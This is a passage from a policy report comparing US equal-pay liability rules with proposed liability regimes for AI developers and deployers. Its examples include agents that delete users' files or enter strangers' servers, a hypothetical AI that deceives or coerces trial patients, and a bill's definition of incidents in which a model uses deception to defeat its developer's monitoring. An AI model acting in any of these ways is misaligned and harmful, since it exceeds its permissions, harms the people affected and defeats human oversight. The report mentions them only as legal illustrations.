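3. The only developers that pay are therefore those that were careless and those that cannot prove they were careful.
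4. Under ordinary negligence law, careful developers also pay nothing and careless ones pay, so the two rules differ mainly when the evidence about care is missing or evenly balanced.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such deletions, the evidence shows that the developer was careful in 60 and careless in 25, and is inconclusive in 15. Under true strict liability, developers pay in all 100 cases. Under ordinary negligence, they pay in the 25 careless cases, assuming that the carelessness caused those deletions. Under strict liability with a due-care defence, they pay in the 25 careless cases and the 15 inconclusive ones, for a total of 40. If better records settled those 15 cases, negligence and strict liability with a due-care defence would give the same results, and the 60 customers who dealt with careful developers would still receive nothing under either rule.

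One difference could remain, depending on how the legislature worded the defence. In a negligence claim, the customer must also prove that the carelessness caused her loss. A careless developer whose only defence was due care might have to pay even if better testing would not have prevented the deletion.

A reversed burden still helps a customer who cannot see how a company tested its agent. It may be the best compromise if legislators think careful developers should not pay. But they should describe the result as negligence with the burden of proof on the developer, and not justify it with arguments for making careful developers pay.

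Massachusetts includes a defence of this kind in its equal pay law, even though the law's list of pay factors is closed. An employer can avoid liability if it has reviewed its pay practices in good faith within the previous three years and made reasonable progress towards removing the gaps between men and women. The review must be reasonable in detail and scope. The laboratory whose consultant missed the technician's $6,000 gap is liable under the federal Act but might escape liability under Massachusetts law. Legislators evidently hoped that more employers would look for pay gaps if looking protected them. As a result, employees whose gaps a reasonable review misses may be unable to recover the money under state law.

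### Risks that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's Product Liability Directive contains a development-risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product on the market or into service, or while the product remained under its control. A developer that keeps updating a model may therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that the defect was undiscoverable when it first released the model.

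This defence is narrower than due care. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the same defence in the previous directive depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. A developer that followed every industry standard but overlooked a published paper describing the defect would be liable.

An English case about infected blood shows how the defence might apply to AI. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), more than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period it had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the defence did not apply because the danger was known, even though nobody could detect it in a particular bag.

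By the same reasoning, a developer could not use the defence merely because its tests had failed to predict one deletion, since developers already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. The developer would probably describe the defect more narrowly and argue that nobody knew this model would delete photographs while installing a program. If a court accepted that description, almost every new failure would count as undiscoverable. The defence would hardly ever succeed if the court instead described the defect as "doing something the user did not ask for".

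The development-risk defence thus works like an open clause, even though it appears in a closed list. The outcome depends on how broadly a judge describes the defect, much as an equal-pay case depends on how broadly a judge reads "factor". The directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg have long done. It also allows new exclusions for particular kinds of product if they serve the public interest and are proportionate. A country could use that option for AI agents, because their makers are best placed to discover new dangers.

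### Excluding a defence by name

California's AB 316, which Hugging Face's supporters have invoked against OpenAI, bars companies from using one defence, that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. Unlike the Equal Pay Act, it does not list the defences that are allowed.

The exclusion is narrow. Suppose the woman who lost her family photographs sues the agent's developer in California. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to delete them. It can still try to prove that the backup program deleted them or that someone else was partly to blame, because AB 316 preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It can also argue that no careful company would have foreseen the deletion. In a negligence case, that argument may give the developer much of the protection that the autonomy defence would have given. Judges will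 have to distinguish the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself from permitted evidence that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

AB 316 is most useful where the other defences are open-ended, because it stops companies from using a system's independence as an excuse in itself. A closed list would exclude that excuse without naming it, along with others that legislators had not thought of. But a deserving new defence would have to wait for an amendment. A legislature could reduce the delay by letting a regulator add specific defences after public consultation, much as the Secretary of Labor can add exceptions to the federal pensions statute. New defences would then apply only to future harms, and developers could not invent them during a lawsuit.

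## How state of mind affects the remedy

A laboratory with no listed defence owes the technician her missing pay even if its managers sincerely believed that her salary was lawful. The total can still range from $12,000 to $36,000, depending on what they believed and whether they had good reason to believe it. An AI law could likewise use a company's knowledge only to decide how much it owes, not whether it is liable, though this works better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes.

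### Back pay and the equal sum

The technician receives back pay, the difference between her salary and her comparator's, and the same amount again as liquidated damages. The statute fixes this second sum by formula so that she does not have to prove further losses. The Supreme Court explained in Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil (1945) that liquidated damages compensate workers for the consequences of late wages, which are often too obscure to prove. Someone who is short $500 a month may borrow at high interest or put off a visit to the dentist, and years later she could hardly put a figure on the harm.

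Courts had to double the award in wage cases until 1947, when Congress gave them discretion. Under 29 U.S.C. § 260, a court may reduce or withhold the added amount if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had "reasonable grounds for believing" that it was complying. Honest ignorance is not enough, because an employer that never thought about equal pay had no grounds for that belief.

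The laboratory's annual salary audit was no defence to liability, but it could reduce the amount the laboratory owes. If a competent consultant had checked the salaries and found no problem, the court could decline to order the second payment, though the technician would still receive all her back pay.

Good faith is a complete defence only under § 259, where an employer must prove that it relied in good faith on a written ruling or policy of the agency that enforces the Act. The defence holds even if a court later finds the ruling invalid. It comes from the 1947 wage legislation and is separate from the Act's own four defences. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that followed a regulator's written advice, without excusing every developer that met general safety rules.

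### Two years or three

An employee has two years to sue over each underpayment, or three if the violation was wilful. Congress added the third year in 1966 without explaining why, and appeal courts disagreed about what "wilful" meant until the US Supreme Court settled the question in *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe Co* (1988). In that case, a shoe manufacturer had failed to pay seven mechanics the overtime they were due. The trial judge found the violation wilful because a vice-president knew that the wage statute governed overtime. Almost every employer knows this, so under the judge's test the two-year limit would have protected only the few who did not.

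The justices held, by six votes to three, that a violation is wilful only if the employer knew its conduct was illegal or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. They rejected the government's compromise, which would also have treated a violation as wilful if the employer had no reasonable basis for thinking it was complying, because that would have made negligence enough. The same definition applies to equal pay claims. The claimant must prove wilfulness, but the employer must prove good faith.

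Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. The majority had taken its definition of wilfulness from age discrimination law, where a wilful violation doubles the damages as a punishment. In a wage case, Marshall wrote, wilfulness only gives an underpaid worker a longer period to recover compensation, so a looser test would be enough.

The technician's award therefore depends on what each side can prove.

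| What the evidence establishes | Back pay | Equal sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory had good faith and reasonable grounds | $12,000 (two years) | None | $12,000 |
| Neither good faith nor wilfulness | $12,000 (two years) | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| The laboratory knew or was reckless | $18,000 (three years) | $18,000 | $36,000 |

These figures apply if the gap was a steady $6,000 for at least three years before she sued and if a court persuaded of the laboratory's good faith awards none of the equal sum. They exclude interest, legal fees and any underpayment after she sued.

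An employee underpaid by $6,000 a year for ten years would lose $60,000. Even if the violation was willful, she could recover at most three years of back pay, doubled to $36,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an employer can't defend itself by showing that the unequal pay began before the limitation period, but the employee still can't recover the earlier wages. In a long-running case, she may lose more from the time limit than she gains from the doubling.

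### Raising the lower wage

The laboratory must raise the woman's future salary to $60,000. If it cut the man's to $54,000 instead, he could recover the lost wages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the laboratory cannot comply by transferring new staff into the job at the lower rate or by waiting for the man to leave. It also cannot preserve the gap by letting him keep his old salary as a "red circle" rate, as Corning did with its night inspectors.

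Without this rule, few people would complain, because a woman who did might gain nothing in future pay and cost her colleague $6,000 a year.

The Equal Pay Act forbids only wage cuts that an employer makes "in order to comply". A bank whose model charges a woman 9% and a similar man 7% should likewise have to lower her rate rather than raise his, but it should remain free to raise everyone's rates when its own borrowing costs rise. The same principle would stop a developer from fixing a medical model's lower accuracy for women by making it less accurate for men. It would not help a customer whose files an AI agent has deleted, because there is no better-treated customer to compare her with, and she needs her files back, or their value.

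### A graded remedy for AI harms

Under a graded rule, that customer would receive compensation by proving that the agent deleted her files without permission, whatever the developer knew. She would receive more if she could also prove that the developer had ignored or hidden earlier deletions. Without that evidence, she would lose only the extra money. Under Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supports according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), victims of the worst accidents who lacked such evidence could receive nothing.

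The Act's good-faith test concerns the employer's belief about the law, so it would need new wording for AI developers. A developer is more likely to wonder whether its agent will delete family photographs than whether the deletion would be legal. The court should therefore ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds for believing that its agent would not cause this kind of harm. Test results would be relevant, as the salary audit was for the laboratory, but they could not reduce the customer's basic compensation.

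Doubling the damages does little for her if the photographs have almost no market value. The statute could set a minimum payment, perhaps $1,000, to give her a reason to sue.

Ignoring a known incident is harder to define. A developer with 100 million users has probably received a report of almost every kind of failure. If one earlier report made every later deletion wilful, the test would be as easy to meet as the one the US Supreme Court rejected in the shoe company's case. The law should also consider how the developer responded. Suppose twelve customers report in one month that an agent deleted folders while installing programs. A thirteenth customer should receive the highest award if the developer closed all twelve reports as user error without opening the logs, but not if it investigated and started work on a fix. The Court cited a 1973 wage case in which the employer's violation was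 wilful because it had received two warnings and broken its promises to comply.

For more serious events, a legislature could borrow the definition of a "critical safety incident" from *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and the model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke this. A company that had recorded such an incident could hardly deny knowing about it.

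Higher damages for known incidents might tempt companies not to collect reports, but the Act's burden of proof reduces that temptation. A developer that never looked for failures could not prove reasonable grounds for its confidence, so it would still owe the additional equal sum. A developer that destroyed logs after a complaint should owe the higher award on proof of the destruction alone, because it has removed the evidence of what it knew.

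Claims over hidden incidents also need a different time limit. The time limit for an equal-pay claim generally runs from the underpayment, whether or not the employee knows about it, so an employer can gain by keeping salaries secret. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would give victims six years from the discovery of their injury to sue. That rule is better for AI because a customer may learn only much later that an agent copied her medical records.

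### Capping compensation

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) caps what the operator of a high-risk system owes at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses, regardless of how much the operator knew. Each cap applies to the combined losses of everyone harmed by one operation of the system. If a delivery robot drove into a queue and injured ten people who each lost €500,000, they would share €2 million and receive €200,000 each.

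The draft's preamble justifies the low caps on the ground that they cover harm to a single person from a single operation. This is hard to reconcile with the article that makes several victims share one cap. The preamble also encourages member states to set up temporary compensation funds for losses that far exceed the caps, but it does not specify who would pay into them.

A cap on compensation is easier to defend when the operator is blameless. A clinic that chose a certified system and followed every instruction might reasonably want to know the most it could owe, but it would have a much weaker claim to that protection if it kept using the system after the system had injured two patients. A legislature could cap compensation by default and remove the cap if a victim proved recklessness. The Act's time limits work similarly, normally restricting the technician to two years' back pay but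 allowing a third year for a wilful violation.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends capped strict liability for frontier developers, on the model of nuclear power. It answers the worry that a cap would encourage risk-taking by pointing out that a company cannot pay more than it has. That is a fair defence of a cap close to a company's total resources, but not of a €2 million cap for a company worth billions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to reduce catastrophic risk.

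### Punitive damages for a near miss

American courts normally require malicious or reckless conduct before they award punitive damages, which are added to compensation. Some AI bills already provide for these damages. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill that would let minors and their guardians claim them in chatbot cases. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes dropping the conduct requirement for advanced AI, because a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody able to sue. The developer would instead pay for the risk of catastrophe when its system caused a smaller, related harm, so some developers would pay for much more harm than they caused.

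Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer side effects and sue. A system willing to do this might have done something far worse. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each patient's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

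N is the expected harm for which no court could make the developer pay. CP is the patient's compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for all compensable harms. EP measures how far precautions against her injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve that risk. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

Weil supposes that the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the expected loss, N, would be $80 billion. If ten patients had each lost $200,000, and the same precautions would have protected them all, each would receive $8 billion in punitive damages. If the jury preferred an expert who put the risk at one in ten million, each would receive $800 million.

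The patients would not have to prove malice, but the developer's knowledge would still matter. Weil would base N on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had, or should have had, when it trained or deployed the system. An alarming internal test result could therefore multiply the award.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, that smaller harms linked to catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and that companies would receive only a noisy signal about what to fix. The constitutional objection is serious. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 40,000 times the compensation.

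Weil accepts that the scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there were ten.

### Why doubling suits a pay gap better

Doubling a pay gap avoids most of these difficulties. The laboratory chose both salaries, already owed the technician half of the $24,000 award, and can almost certainly afford the other half. The extra payment also grows with the gap, and a larger gap generally means a more serious violation.

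The size of a catastrophe depends much more on luck. Two developers might release equally dangerous agents, but one shuts down an empty warehouse and the other a hospital. Doubling the losses would punish the second developer far more heavily for the same conduct. Weil's formula is at least meant to measure the risk each developer took, although no jury could measure it precisely.

Doubling can even hurt some victims. Suppose a disaster causes $1 billion in losses and the developer has only $600 million. If the victims share that money in proportion to their losses, each recovers 60%. If the victims who suffered half of the losses prove recklessness and the court doubles their awards, the claims rise to $1.5 billion, and the developer can pay only 40 cents per dollar awarded. Those who proved recklessness then recover 80% of their losses, and the others recover 40%.

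Any extra award should wait until every victim has received full compensation. Civil penalties, which the ARCH Act would let a state attorney general seek, should also wait, because the state would otherwise compete with the victims for the developer's remaining money.

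## Whether such liability changes behaviour

Liability can help prevent harm because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to take precautions and to give up uses that aren't worth the risk. In theory, strict liability encourages both, while negligence mainly encourages precautions. Studies of the 1960s suggest that employers responded to the Equal Pay Act, though unequal pay is a very different harm from an AI catastrophe.

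### Two rules and one precaution

Suppose a company can earn $12,000 by letting an AI system run a client's warehouse for a year, after ordinary costs but before any spending on accidents. The system has a 2% chance of starting a fire that does $1 million of damage to the business next door. A $10,000 monitoring service would cut that chance to 0.5%.

Without monitoring, the expected harm is $20,000 (2% of $1 million). The monitoring service costs $10,000 and reduces expected harm by $15,000, to $5,000, so it is worth buying. But the total cost of using the system is then $15,000, including the remaining risk, which is more than the company earns, so it would be better not to use the system at all.

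Under a negligence rule, a court would probably find the company careless if it had skipped the monitoring. The company therefore pays $10,000 for monitoring to avoid $20,000 in expected damages, and owes nothing if a fire starts anyway. It expects to keep $2,000, so it goes ahead, and the neighbour bears the remaining risk.

A strictly liable company pays for every fire. Monitoring still lowers its expected costs from $20,000 to $15,000. But the company would lose $3,000 even with monitoring, so it turns the client down.

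| Rule | Expected cost to the company without monitoring | With monitoring | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $10,000 | Uses the system without monitoring |
| Negligence | $20,000 | $10,000 | Uses the system with monitoring |
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $15,000 | Does not use the system |

The reasoning comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), in which the Harvard economist Steven Shavell used the example of driving. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence has no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to go out, and may take the car "on a mere whim". A strictly liable driver goes out only when the trip is worth more than the expected cost of hitting someone.

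*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives a general model. Let *x* be what a company spends on care each time it engages in an activity, *p(x)* the probability of an accident each time, *h* the harm from an accident, *z* the number of times the company engages in the activity, and *b(z)* the total benefit. Society does best when *b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)* is as large as possible. A strictly liable company maximises the same quantity, because it pays *h* after every accident. Under a negligence rule, a company chooses the right level of care, *x\**, and then maximises *b(z) − zx\**, which leaves out the harm from accidents that happen despite that care.

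In the warehouse example, a strictly liable company would keep taking clients until the next one brought in less than $15,000. Under negligence, the threshold would be $10,000. If six clients offered $20,000, $18,000, $16,000, $14,000, $12,000 and $9,000, the company would serve three under strict liability and five under negligence. Together, the two extra clients would bring in $26,000 and cost $30,000.

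Negligence law could in principle limit the number of clients too, but a court would have to decide how many were too many. The same difficulty affects any precaution that a court cannot easily observe or assess, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. In later work, Shavell (2024) gives this as one of two reasons why strict liability tends to reduce risk better, since it rewards every kind of care and not only the kinds that courts can assess. Much of an AI developer's care is hard for courts to assess. A court can check whether OpenAI had a sandbox, but it would find it much harder to decide whether 10,000 agents were too many for one test, or how closely an engineer should have read the logs.

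A due-care defence would remove this advantage. If the warehouse company could avoid liability by proving it had bought the monitoring service, it would accept the $12,000 client again.

### What the calculation assumes

Shavell's 1980 article assumes that nobody minds risk for its own sake and that the legal system costs nothing to run, and it ignores who ends up richer or poorer. The warehouse example also assumes that the company knows the odds and can pay $1 million, that the court sets damages equal to the harm, and that the neighbour can prove what started the fire.

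The last condition matters greatly for AI. If fires destroy the evidence half the time, a strictly liable company expects to pay only $10,000 in damages without monitoring. Monitoring would reduce that to $2,500 but cost $10,000, so the company would skip it, accept the client and keep $2,000. A legislature that wants strict liability to change behaviour needs a rule about logs at least as much as a rule about fault.

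Liability does not deter anyone if suing costs more than the victim lost. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim is certain to lose $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which would reduce the chance of the loss to 1%. A lawsuit costs $200, so the victim won't sue and the injurer has no reason to spend the $1. If victims could commit to suing, the expected social cost would fall from $100 to $4. The woman whose family photographs disappeared is in the same position, and a minimum payment would give the developer a reason to guard against losses like hers.

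Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Strict liability brings more claims, because victims need not prove carelessness, but each claim should be cheaper to resolve. Shavell does not think theory can settle which rule costs more overall.

Victims' behaviour can matter too. If drivers pay for every accident with a careful pedestrian, pedestrians have too little reason to walk less. No rule based only on care and harm can make both sides limit their activity correctly, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to have the right incentive. Shavell's answer is to ask whose activity matters more. That question is easy to answer for the Hugging Face breach, since the company could hardly have avoided the danger by hosting fewer models. The answer is less obvious for customers who choose how much of their work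 to hand to an agent.

Customers also differ from strangers because they pay for the service. If they know exactly how risky an agent is, they will take that risk into account and avoid the bad ones, whatever the liability rule. If they underestimate the risk, they will buy too much, and strict liability corrects this by adding the expected damage to the price. Few people who install an agent know how often it deletes the wrong folder, so the case for strict liability extends to customers as well as strangers.

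### Women's wages after 1964

Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart (2023) argue in *How the 1963 Equal Pay Act and 1964 Civil Rights Act Shaped ...* that the gender pay gap had been widening since the Second World War, and that the two laws stopped it from widening further. Many economists had concluded that the Equal Pay Act achieved little, because women's median earnings among full-time, year-round workers stayed at around 60% of men's for fifteen years after Congress passed it.

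The first test compares the 22 states that already had equal pay laws with the 28 that did not. If the federal laws worked, women's wages should have risen faster in the second group. Census and survey data show that by 1968 they had risen about 9% more there. Most of the difference appeared between 1964 and 1965, just after the Act took effect. Men's wages in those 28 states did not jump that year, but they grew somewhat faster later in the decade, so part of the 9% could have another cause.

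The second test compares jobs rather than states. Bailey and her colleagues divided workers into 942 groups by industry, occupation and region, and measured how much more men earned than women in each group in 1960. After 1964, women's wages grew fastest where that gap had been widest. In a group with an average gap, the gain was about 11% by 1968, equal to 58% of the difference between men and women in the same narrowly defined job. Men's wages did not follow this pattern. The gains went mostly to the lowest-paid women, with little sign of any above the median.

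Neither test can separate the effects of the Equal Pay Act from those of Title VII. The timing favours the Act as the explanation, since Title VII took effect only in July 1965 and the government hardly enforced its ban on sex discrimination before the 1970s. The tests also cannot separate the effect of the Act's strict liability from that of government inspections. The Labor Department told its staff to check for equal pay during every wage inspection, and employers already knew that the department could make them pay. By 1965, about 80% of complaints had led to back pay. In the Act's first ten years, some 140,000 workers received $475 million in 2022 dollars, or roughly $3,400 each. An AI statute that relied only on private lawsuits would lack that kind of enforcement and might not work as quickly.

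Some employers found ways to avoid the Act's requirements. Four days after it took effect for most workers, the head of a Virginia manufacturing company told the Washington Post that the company had planned to hire women but decided not to because of the equal pay law. An Ohio manufacturer said it would downgrade some women's jobs and give the better-paid duties to men.

The employment figures only partly fit these accounts. Bailey's comparison of states found no fall in women's employment. The comparison of jobs found that by 1968, in a group with an average pay gap, women's employment was about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been, and men's was about 6% lower. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

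*The Labor Market Effects of Sex and Race Discrimination Laws* (Neumark and Stock, 2006) found a clearer effect from the state equal pay laws that came before the federal Act. Those laws reduced the employment of both Black and white women relative to men. An earlier version of the research, *The Effects of Race and Sex Discrimination Laws* (2001), also found some evidence that they raised women's relative earnings. The state laws covered pay alone, so an employer who didn't want to pay women more could lawfully stop hiring them. The laws also differed from one another (Michigan's, for example, applied only to manufacturing), so the results may not carry over to the federal Act.

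Employers could have avoided liability under the Equal Pay Act by refusing to hire women, but Title VII prohibited this. A legislature has no comparable remedy if AI developers respond to strict liability by leaving a market, since it can hardly order them to offer a diagnostic model to hospitals.

### Charges and lawsuits today

Federal enforcement of the Act is now slight. The EEOC took over enforcement from the Labor Department under a 1978 plan. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists 955 equal pay charges (formal complaints to the agency) in fiscal year 2022, 1,012 in 2023 and 1,116 in 2024. These are a little over 1% of all charges. The EEOC received 88,201 charges of all kinds in 2025 and about as many in 2024.

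Most equal pay charges fail at the EEOC. The agency closed 1,143 of them in 2020, according to its *Equal Pay Act Charge Data* (2021). About 21% ended in a settlement or another outcome favourable to the worker, and 61% ended in a decision not to investigate further. That decision does not mean that the employer had obeyed the law. Workers received $10.7 million, but some of it may have had little to do with unequal pay, because many of the charges also alleged other kinds of discrimination.

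The EEOC seldom sues under the Act. Its *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* counts 43 suits with Equal Pay Act claims in ten years, with eleven in 2017, two in 2024 and none in 2025. The figures exclude suits brought by employees, who can sue without going to the agency first, so they do not measure how often claimants win.

A small number of cases could mean that employers obey the Act or that underpaid women never find out. If a negligence rule worked perfectly, nobody would be liable, because every company would take due care. An AI liability law will create the same ambiguity. If nobody sues over deleted files in the law's first five years, developers may have made their agents safer, or customers may have blamed their own computers.

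### Would useful services disappear?

Strict liability is supposed to stop some uses of AI, but it can also stop good ones. The warehouse company turned down a client because the job would earn it $12,000 and cost it $15,000. If the system also saved local shops $8,000 through faster deliveries, the total benefit would be $20,000, and the job ought to go ahead. The company would still turn it down, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

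A strictly liable AI developer could try to charge more. In the 1980 article's example, strictly liable taxi firms would raise their fares, and passengers who valued the ride enough would still travel. Raising prices works if the people who benefit are customers, but it works badly for a free tool or for a medical model whose discoveries help patients at other hospitals.

A second problem is that applying strict liability only to AI could give companies a reason to keep human workers who cause more harm. Suppose human van drivers cause four crashes in a million miles, one of them through carelessness, a driverless van causes two, and each crash costs $100,000. If human drivers remain under negligence law, a delivery company pays $100,000 per million miles for their crashes, but $200,000 for the driverless van's crashes under strict liability.

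A legislature could avoid this by making the company strictly liable for both kinds of van. It could instead keep the negligence rule where AI does a job that people now do under it, and apply strict liability to new dangers such as agents that enter strangers' servers. The second option is easier to pass and would exempt most medical models from strict liability, which fits the earlier difficulty of deciding when a missed tumour is anybody's fault.

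Public money can also keep suppliers of essential services in the market. In the 1980s several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines as lawsuits multiplied. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme funded by a small tax on each dose. Injured children can receive compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The scheme kept vaccines available, but it also weakened manufacturers' incentive to prevent injuries, since the tax does not depend on how safe each company's product is.

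### Large firms and insolvent ones

Start-ups often argue that strict liability favours their largest competitors. A $50 million judgment would close a company with thirty employees, while a company worth a trillion dollars employs its own lawyers and can treat the judgment as a cost of business.

Defending a negligence case is also expensive, so the cost of lawyers matters less than it seems to. A small developer would have to pay experts to show that its testing met the industry standard, which its largest competitors had probably set.

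Bankruptcy can even give the small company an advantage. If the company in the warehouse example has only $400,000, it cannot lose more than that, so a 2% chance of a fire has an expected cost of $8,000 rather than $20,000. Monitoring would save it $6,000 but cost $10,000, so the company accepts the client, skips the monitoring and expects to keep $4,000. A richer and more cautious competitor would have turned the client down.

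The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could likewise try to escape liability by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with little money.

Insolvency can also reverse the usual ranking of strict liability and negligence. If the warehouse company has $550,000, its expected costs under strict liability are $11,000 without monitoring and $12,750 with it, so it doesn't buy the monitoring. Under negligence, buying the $10,000 service would remove the whole $11,000 in expected liability, so the company would buy it. For some poorly funded companies, then, negligence leads to more care than strict liability does.

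Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, and the European Parliament's draft would have required it for high-risk systems. An insurer that covered the full $1 million would charge at least $20,000 without monitoring and $5,000 with it. The company would then face the same costs as a rich one, and would refuse the client. This works only if the insurer can check whether the monitoring is in place. If it cannot, Shavell's survey suggests that companies will generally buy only partial cover, which leaves them some reason to be careful.

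### Insurance for AI losses

Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some of their policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude such claims.

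The main worry is that many claims could arrive together. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, can expect about 100 claims a year, totalling $5 million. If all 10,000 use the same model, a faulty update might instead create a 1% chance that they all claim at once. The average is still $5 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $500 million. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one supplier's mistake.

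Insurers that exclude AI from general policies may still be willing to cover it separately. Most general policies have no terms on AI, so an insurer that never priced the risk has good reason to exclude it and sell separate cover. Some already do. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer has to measure the tool's performance before writing such a policy, and can therefore charge more for a bad tool.

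The amounts insured are small compared with the harms that worry legislators. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage needed to count as catastrophic under the ARCH Act.

American nuclear insurance suggests one way to go further. The operator of each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI developers would give each of them a reason to watch the others. It might also discourage small companies from entering the field, and it would still run out in a disaster that cost $100 billion. Beyond the pool's limit, liability can't compensate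 victims or give developers any more reason to be careful. A legislature that fears losses that large needs rules that apply before release, such as mandatory tests or a power to halt deployment.

### Pay cases and rare disasters

The pay studies are better evidence for a law on frequent, modest AI harms than for one on catastrophes. An employer in 1964 knew what it paid each worker, could correct a gap in the next pay packet and could usually afford the back pay. The gains were largest in low-paid work, where it was easier to judge whether two jobs were equal and inspectors concentrated their visits. A bank that charges women more, or a developer whose agent deletes a few thousand folders a year, is in a fairly similar position. Either could measure and fix the problem, and would face claims if it did not.

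Catastrophes are too rare to provide such practice. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 each year, there would be a 94% chance of having none in sixty years. A liability rule that halved the annual risk would raise that chance to 97%. Nobody could tell from sixty years without a catastrophe whether the rule had worked, and a developer could ignore it without ever paying damages.

Employers' attempts to avoid the Act may be more instructive. Some technically complied by changing job titles or hiring men. An AI developer facing ruinous liability would have more to gain from similar steps, such as licensing its model through a foreign company or training it with slightly too little computing power for the AI liability statute to apply.

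## A sample rule on the Act's pattern, applied to two cases

The Act's pattern works best for frequent, modest harms, such as an inflated interest rate or an AI agent entering a stranger's server. The rule below, written for this report as an illustration, covers those two harms.

1. A deployer must compensate anyone to whom its AI system does either of these harms:
   - charging a borrower more than the average for borrowers of the other sex with the same income, debts, repayment record and loan;
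   - entering a computer system without the owner's permission.
2. The claimant need not prove intent or carelessness.
3. The deployer escapes liability only by proving, as more likely than not, that:
   - a recorded fact about the borrower or the loan accounts for the whole price difference, and using that fact either does not disadvantage one sex or is a proportionate way to predict repayment;
   - the developer changed the system without giving the deployer a reasonable chance to test the change, and the change caused the harm, in which case the developer is liable instead;
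   - someone outside the deployer's control, with no contract with it about the system, caused the harm despite precautions against foreseeable interference;
   - the law required what the system did; or
   - the claimant caused the harm deliberately.
4. The deployer owes the claimant's loss and the same amount again. It does not owe the second amount if it proves that it had reasonable grounds for believing the system would not cause this kind of harm. It owes three times the loss if the claimant proves that it ignored earlier harms of the same kind. It must also lower an overcharged borrower's rate.
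5. The deployer must keep the system's records for a year, or for the life of a loan. If it has not, and the claimant shows that the system had the opportunity to cause the harm, the court presumes that it did.
6. A deployer that has paid may recover part of the loss from the developer, according to how much each contributed, but not the additional amounts.

The list of defences has no catch-all, because a clause as broad as the one the Second Circuit applied to the culinary school would let a bank rely on almost any detail in its model as a defence. Reasonable care is not a defence. The sample rule normally makes only the deployer liable, so that the victim knows whom to sue, whereas Hawley's bill on AI agents covers both developers and operators. A developer that runs its own agents counts as their deployer, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI under the rule.

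### The lender

Suppose a man and a woman each borrow $50,000 from a bank for five years and pay only interest until the end. They have the same income, debts and repayment record. The bank's AI model sets her rate at 9% and his at 7%, which is also the average for men who match her. She pays $1,000 a year more than he does and sues after two years.

Her prima facie case consists of her own rate and the bank's records of matching men. Existing law covers part of this ground. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of sex in any part of a credit transaction. The Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the definition of "creditor", which includes anyone who regularly extends or arranges credit, so the bank is plainly a creditor, but the company that sold it the model may not be.

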